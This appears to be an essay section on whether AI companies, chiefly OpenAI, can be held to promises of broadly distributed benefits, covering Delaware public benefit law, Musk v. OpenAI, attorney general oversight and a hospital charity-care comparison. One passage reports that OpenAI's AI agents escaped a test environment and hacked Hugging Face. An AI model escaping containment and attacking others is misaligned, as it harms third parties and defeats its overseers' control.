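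India has concentrated on computing power. By late 2025, its government had made about 38,000 AI chips available to researchers and startups at subsidised prices. This helps laboratories that couldn't otherwise afford them, but it is only about 2% of what OpenAI alone was using.

A national model shifts power from a company to a government, which is an improvement only if people can hold that government to account. A ministry that ran the country's only chatbot could stop it from answering awkward questions about the ministry. The Swiss approach is safer, because anyone who distrusts the official version can run their own.

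Legislators could also leave ownership unchanged and limit what owners may do. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose rules like those that once made railways and telephone companies serve all customers on equal terms. They cite an estimate that application developers paid more than $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025. Some of these developers compete with products that the AI companies sell.

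The main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Claude. Anthropic cut off its access in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival. The proposed rules would bar a model provider from cutting off a customer for competing with it, giving its own products faster service, or using customers' data to copy their products.

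Anthropic's side has some merit, since a company short of computing power has to turn someone away. But a small developer can't plan a business around a supplier that may drop it because of a rumour. The rules would help free users indirectly, by keeping more independent products available to them. They wouldn't give anyone a right to a free account, and they wouldn't have prevented the order against Fable.

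When Ramzanali and Wheeler wrote in May 2026, their rules were still proposals in the United States. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bars the largest technology platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission had recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI.

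## Who can hold a company to its promise

OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity is a legal duty because it is the stated purpose of a charity. The people who are supposed to benefit can't sue to enforce it, but two state attorneys general can, and so can OpenAI's larger shareholders in some cases. None of the rules they could rely on requires OpenAI to measure how widely it spreads the benefits.

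### A charity that appoints the company's board

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs ChatGPT. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, but it holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint every director. It can also remove directors, although Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that others can too.

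OpenAI originally proposed that the nonprofit stop overseeing the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company changed its plan after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object to the new plan in return for about 20 commitments.

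The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to have the same mission as the Foundation. The company can't change that mission without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change. At least once a year, the company must publish a report that shows its progress toward the mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

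The strictest term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. But decisions about free users' computing power, subscription prices and which languages to improve first are mostly not about safety, so the directors may weigh shareholders' interests when making them.

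The closest thing to a duty to distribute benefits comes from OpenAI's Charter. The Delaware terms commit the company to carrying out its mission using the Charter's principles, including the one on broadly distributed benefits. But the Charter sets no target or measure, so it is hard to say what would count as failure.

Critics also doubt that the Foundation really controls the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since provided some evidence of intervention on safety. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two model releases to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Nobody has reported a similar intervention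 over prices or free access.

The two boards are also nearly the same. By October 2026, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who wasn't on the company's board. At trial, a lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. After some resistance, he answered, "I have no present intent of doing so", Local News Matters reported.

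### What Delaware requires of directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, such as Google's parent company Alphabet, must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders. They may help other people only as a means to that end. Google DeepMind's mission of benefiting humanity therefore has little legal force of its own.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives directors of these companies a different duty. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The law doesn't fix how much weight each gets, and a person's interest in the public benefit doesn't give directors a duty to that person. A user in Malawi is part of the humanity that OpenAI promises to benefit, but its directors owe her no duty that she could enforce.

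Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so 2% would be worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft easily qualify. Once a company lists on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so 400 people with $5,000 of OpenAI stock each could sue together. Going public would therefore make the mission easier to enforce in this one respect.

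They would probably lose, because the law protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a Delaware court applied this test. MPower Financing, a student-loan company short of cash, had accepted a deal that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders objected that the directors hadn't looked hard enough for a better offer. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to get the highest price in such a deal, and it dismissed the claim because the shareholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested.

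Suppose OpenAI's directors can spend $1 billion on better free service in poor countries or keep the money for investors. If they study the question and have no personal stake in it, the law will very likely protect either decision. It allows directors to put the public ahead of profit but doesn't require them to.

The word "disinterested" could matter more at OpenAI than at most companies. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Altman and two colleagues held shares in Cerebras, a chip maker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. Altman testified that he had disclosed his conflicts of interest and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate. A shareholder who could prove otherwise would have a stronger case, but it would be about self-dealing, not about who benefits from ChatGPT.

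Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it admits in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". To address this, Anthropic created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave the trust the power to choose a majority of the board. This may make directors more independent of investors, but it gives the public no vote and no right to sue.

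Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three put money before mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal form. That may be too sweeping, since Kolter's committee delayed releases that would presumably have earned money. But she is right that all three depend on investors to pay for computing power, and that investors can refuse to provide more money.

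### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk brought the case that came closest to testing the mission in court. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and argued that OpenAI held this money in a charitable trust and could use it only for the charitable purpose for which he gave it. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching that trust and enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

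OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain purely a nonprofit, and that Musk knew about plans for a for-profit arm and had wanted to control it himself. Its lawyers had addressed the charity's assets a year earlier in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), after a group of nonprofits and labour leaders asked Bonta to intervene. They argued that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the business in 2019 for a fair price, based on an independent valuation, and had received shares in return. They compared the arrangement to that of Mozilla, a foundation that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

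On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, stress that the decision was about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or was fulfilling it.

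Musk said he would appeal. Murray and Andhov expected the appeal court to consider only a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk had won completely, the case might have revealed little about distribution. He was complaining about who profits from OpenAI, and a purely nonprofit OpenAI could still have reached only rich countries.

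Altman's defence of OpenAI's record at trial relied mainly on the charity's wealth. According to Local News Matters, he called the work "hugely beneficial", spoke of the Foundation's plans to fund research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and said he didn't believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through donations. He isn't reported to have offered free ChatGPT as proof that OpenAI was keeping its promise.

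OpenAI's lawyers had used that argument with Bonta. In their 2025 letter, they claimed that OpenAI "has continued to deliver on its mission through freely available intelligence", and cited more than 500 million users. They gave no evidence about what those users gained or who wasn't among them, and Bonta's agreement with OpenAI doesn't address whether they were right. Jennings counted access to information for "underserved communities" among AI's potential benefits, but she didn't set a test for it either.

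### Two officials for eight billion people

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice accepts that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Attorney General Jennings therefore represents about 8 billion people, although she is elected only by voters in Delaware, which has about a million residents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supervises charities that hold assets in his state, and he can let a private person sue on the state's behalf. Musk asked for that permission in the OpenAI dispute, and Bonta's office refused.

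Leaving this power with officials is practical, because a charity that anyone could sue for neglecting humanity might spend its money on lawyers. But a case then depends on an official with a small staff and other priorities, who may also want to keep a large employer in the state. The California agreement opens by describing OpenAI's contributions to jobs and tax revenue, and its first term is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

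Bonta has shown he is willing to sue. In November 2026 he sued the Foundation and the company over an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it had been working constructively with his office.

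He brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and accused OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. A similar case about the distribution of benefits would be difficult, because American courts usually assume that no reasonable customer relies on vague boasts, and "benefits all of humanity" is very vague. If a company falsely claimed that 40% of its free users lived in low-income countries, a regulator would have a specific claim to disprove.

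Even a state could have trouble getting the information. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with public documents, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could also withdraw the Foundation's tax exemption, but that would take money from the charity without giving anyone better access to AI.

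### Free care at American hospitals

Charity law has dealt with free service for much longer than AI companies have. In England, a tribunal ruled in 2011 that a charitable private school must do more than a token amount for people who can't afford its fees, but largely let the school's trustees decide how much. The United States has the most detailed rules, which apply to nonprofit hospitals. These hospitals pay no federal income tax and usually no local property tax.

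Until 1969, the IRS expected these hospitals to treat people who couldn't pay, as far as the hospital could afford it. It then adopted a looser standard, under which a hospital can qualify by promoting the health of its community, for example by running an emergency room open to everyone. Poor patients and groups representing them challenged the change. In 1976 the Supreme Court dismissed their case without deciding whether the new standard was lawful, because they couldn't show that the standard had caused hospitals to turn patients away. As with OpenAI, the people the charity was supposed to serve had no right to enforce its purpose.

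Hospitals do have to publish figures. Since 2009 they have filed a form called Schedule H with their yearly tax return, reporting free and discounted care for poor patients, losses on patients covered by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), training, research and community health programmes. They must also have a written policy on who qualifies for free care, and study local health needs every three years.

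Hospitals report the cost of this care, minus any payment they received for it. If an operation has a list price of $10,000 but costs the hospital $3,000, and a poor patient pays $500, the hospital reports a benefit of $2,500. Activities that a hospital runs mainly for marketing don't count.

The same method would shrink the apparent size of OpenAI's gift. Suppose a free user costs $1 a month to serve and brings in 40 cents of advertising revenue. OpenAI would then report 60 cents a month for that user, rather than the $20 price of a Plus subscription. For a billion free users, that is $7.2 billion a year instead of $240 billion. If free accounts exist mainly to attract subscribers, a strict accountant might not count them at all. The method would also exclude a well-paid engineer who uses free ChatGPT, because hospitals count free care only for patients who qualify by need.

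Even with these rules, people disagree about whether hospitals give enough. KFF, a health research organisation, estimated that nonprofit hospitals' tax exemption was worth about $28 billion in 2020, while their free and discounted care cost about $16 billion. The American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals, valued their total community benefits that year at about $129 billion, almost ten times the federal tax they avoided. The two sides roughly agree about the federal tax, though KFF also included state and local taxes. They mainly disagree about whether training, research and losses on publicly insured patients should count as charity.

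The federal standard has no minimum. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the IRS had not in the previous ten years revoked any hospital's tax exemption for providing too little benefit. Illinois has been stricter. In 2010 its supreme court upheld the denial of a property tax exemption to a hospital that had given free or discounted care to only 302 of about 110,000 patients in a year. The state later passed a law requiring exempt hospitals to provide qualifying services worth at least as much as the property tax they would otherwise owe.

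The comparison between hospitals and AI companies has limits. Tax-exempt hospitals arguably owe the public free service in return for their exemption, but OpenAI Group is a taxable business and has no such obligation. Cost is also a poor measure of benefit, which is a problem too when economists use it to count free AI in GDP. A report on the mission would therefore need to cover how the service affected people as well as what the company spent.

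### What a report on distribution would contain

Delaware law already outlines such a report. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of its success. Ebrahim (2026) describes a yearly public report as a general duty of public benefit corporations, but in Delaware the statement can stay private. OpenAI must publish annually only because it agreed to with the attorneys general. As Ebrahim points out, the board still chooses what to report. If OpenAI's board chose weekly users as its standard, it could report 1.2 billion of them as evidence of success.

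Hospitals' experience suggests that a better version would use fixed definitions, report net costs and count people in need separately. The table lists what it might contain and what AI companies already publish.

| Item | What companies publish |
|---|---|
| People using the free product, by country and income | OpenAI: total users, regional growth and some country rankings. Anthropic: an index of Claude use by country. Microsoft: estimated adoption of all AI by country |
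| Model, limits and advertising that free users get | OpenAI: most of this, in its help pages and release notes |
| Cost of free service, minus advertising revenue | Apparently nobody |
| Effects on users, from randomised trials | OpenAI and Google: single studies with partners |
| Income that people lose because of the product | Apparently nobody |
| Targets set in advance, and an outside audit | Apparently nobody |

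Companies could do most of this. They know what their computing costs, and could survey a random sample of free users about income and shared accounts. A company could not calculate precisely how much income people lose because of its product, but it could give outside economists the data they need and publish the economists' estimates, including the uncertain ones.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due by late October 2026, and the company had not published it when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance in September. The coalition listed eight topics for the report to cover, including the safety committee's powers, directors' conflicts of interest and the effect of a share listing. All eight concern safety or governance, so even these critics did not ask OpenAI to show who benefits.

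The attorneys general could ask without any new law. OpenAI has agreed to give Bonta's office timely information about its progress toward its mission, which includes benefiting "all of humanity". Anthropic has no such agreement and, as Willison (2026) notes, doesn't have to file the yearly public tax return that a charity does. It has filed to list its shares, which will bring detailed public accounts. But securities law requires those accounts to inform investors about the business, which a company can do without disclosing how many of its free users are poor.
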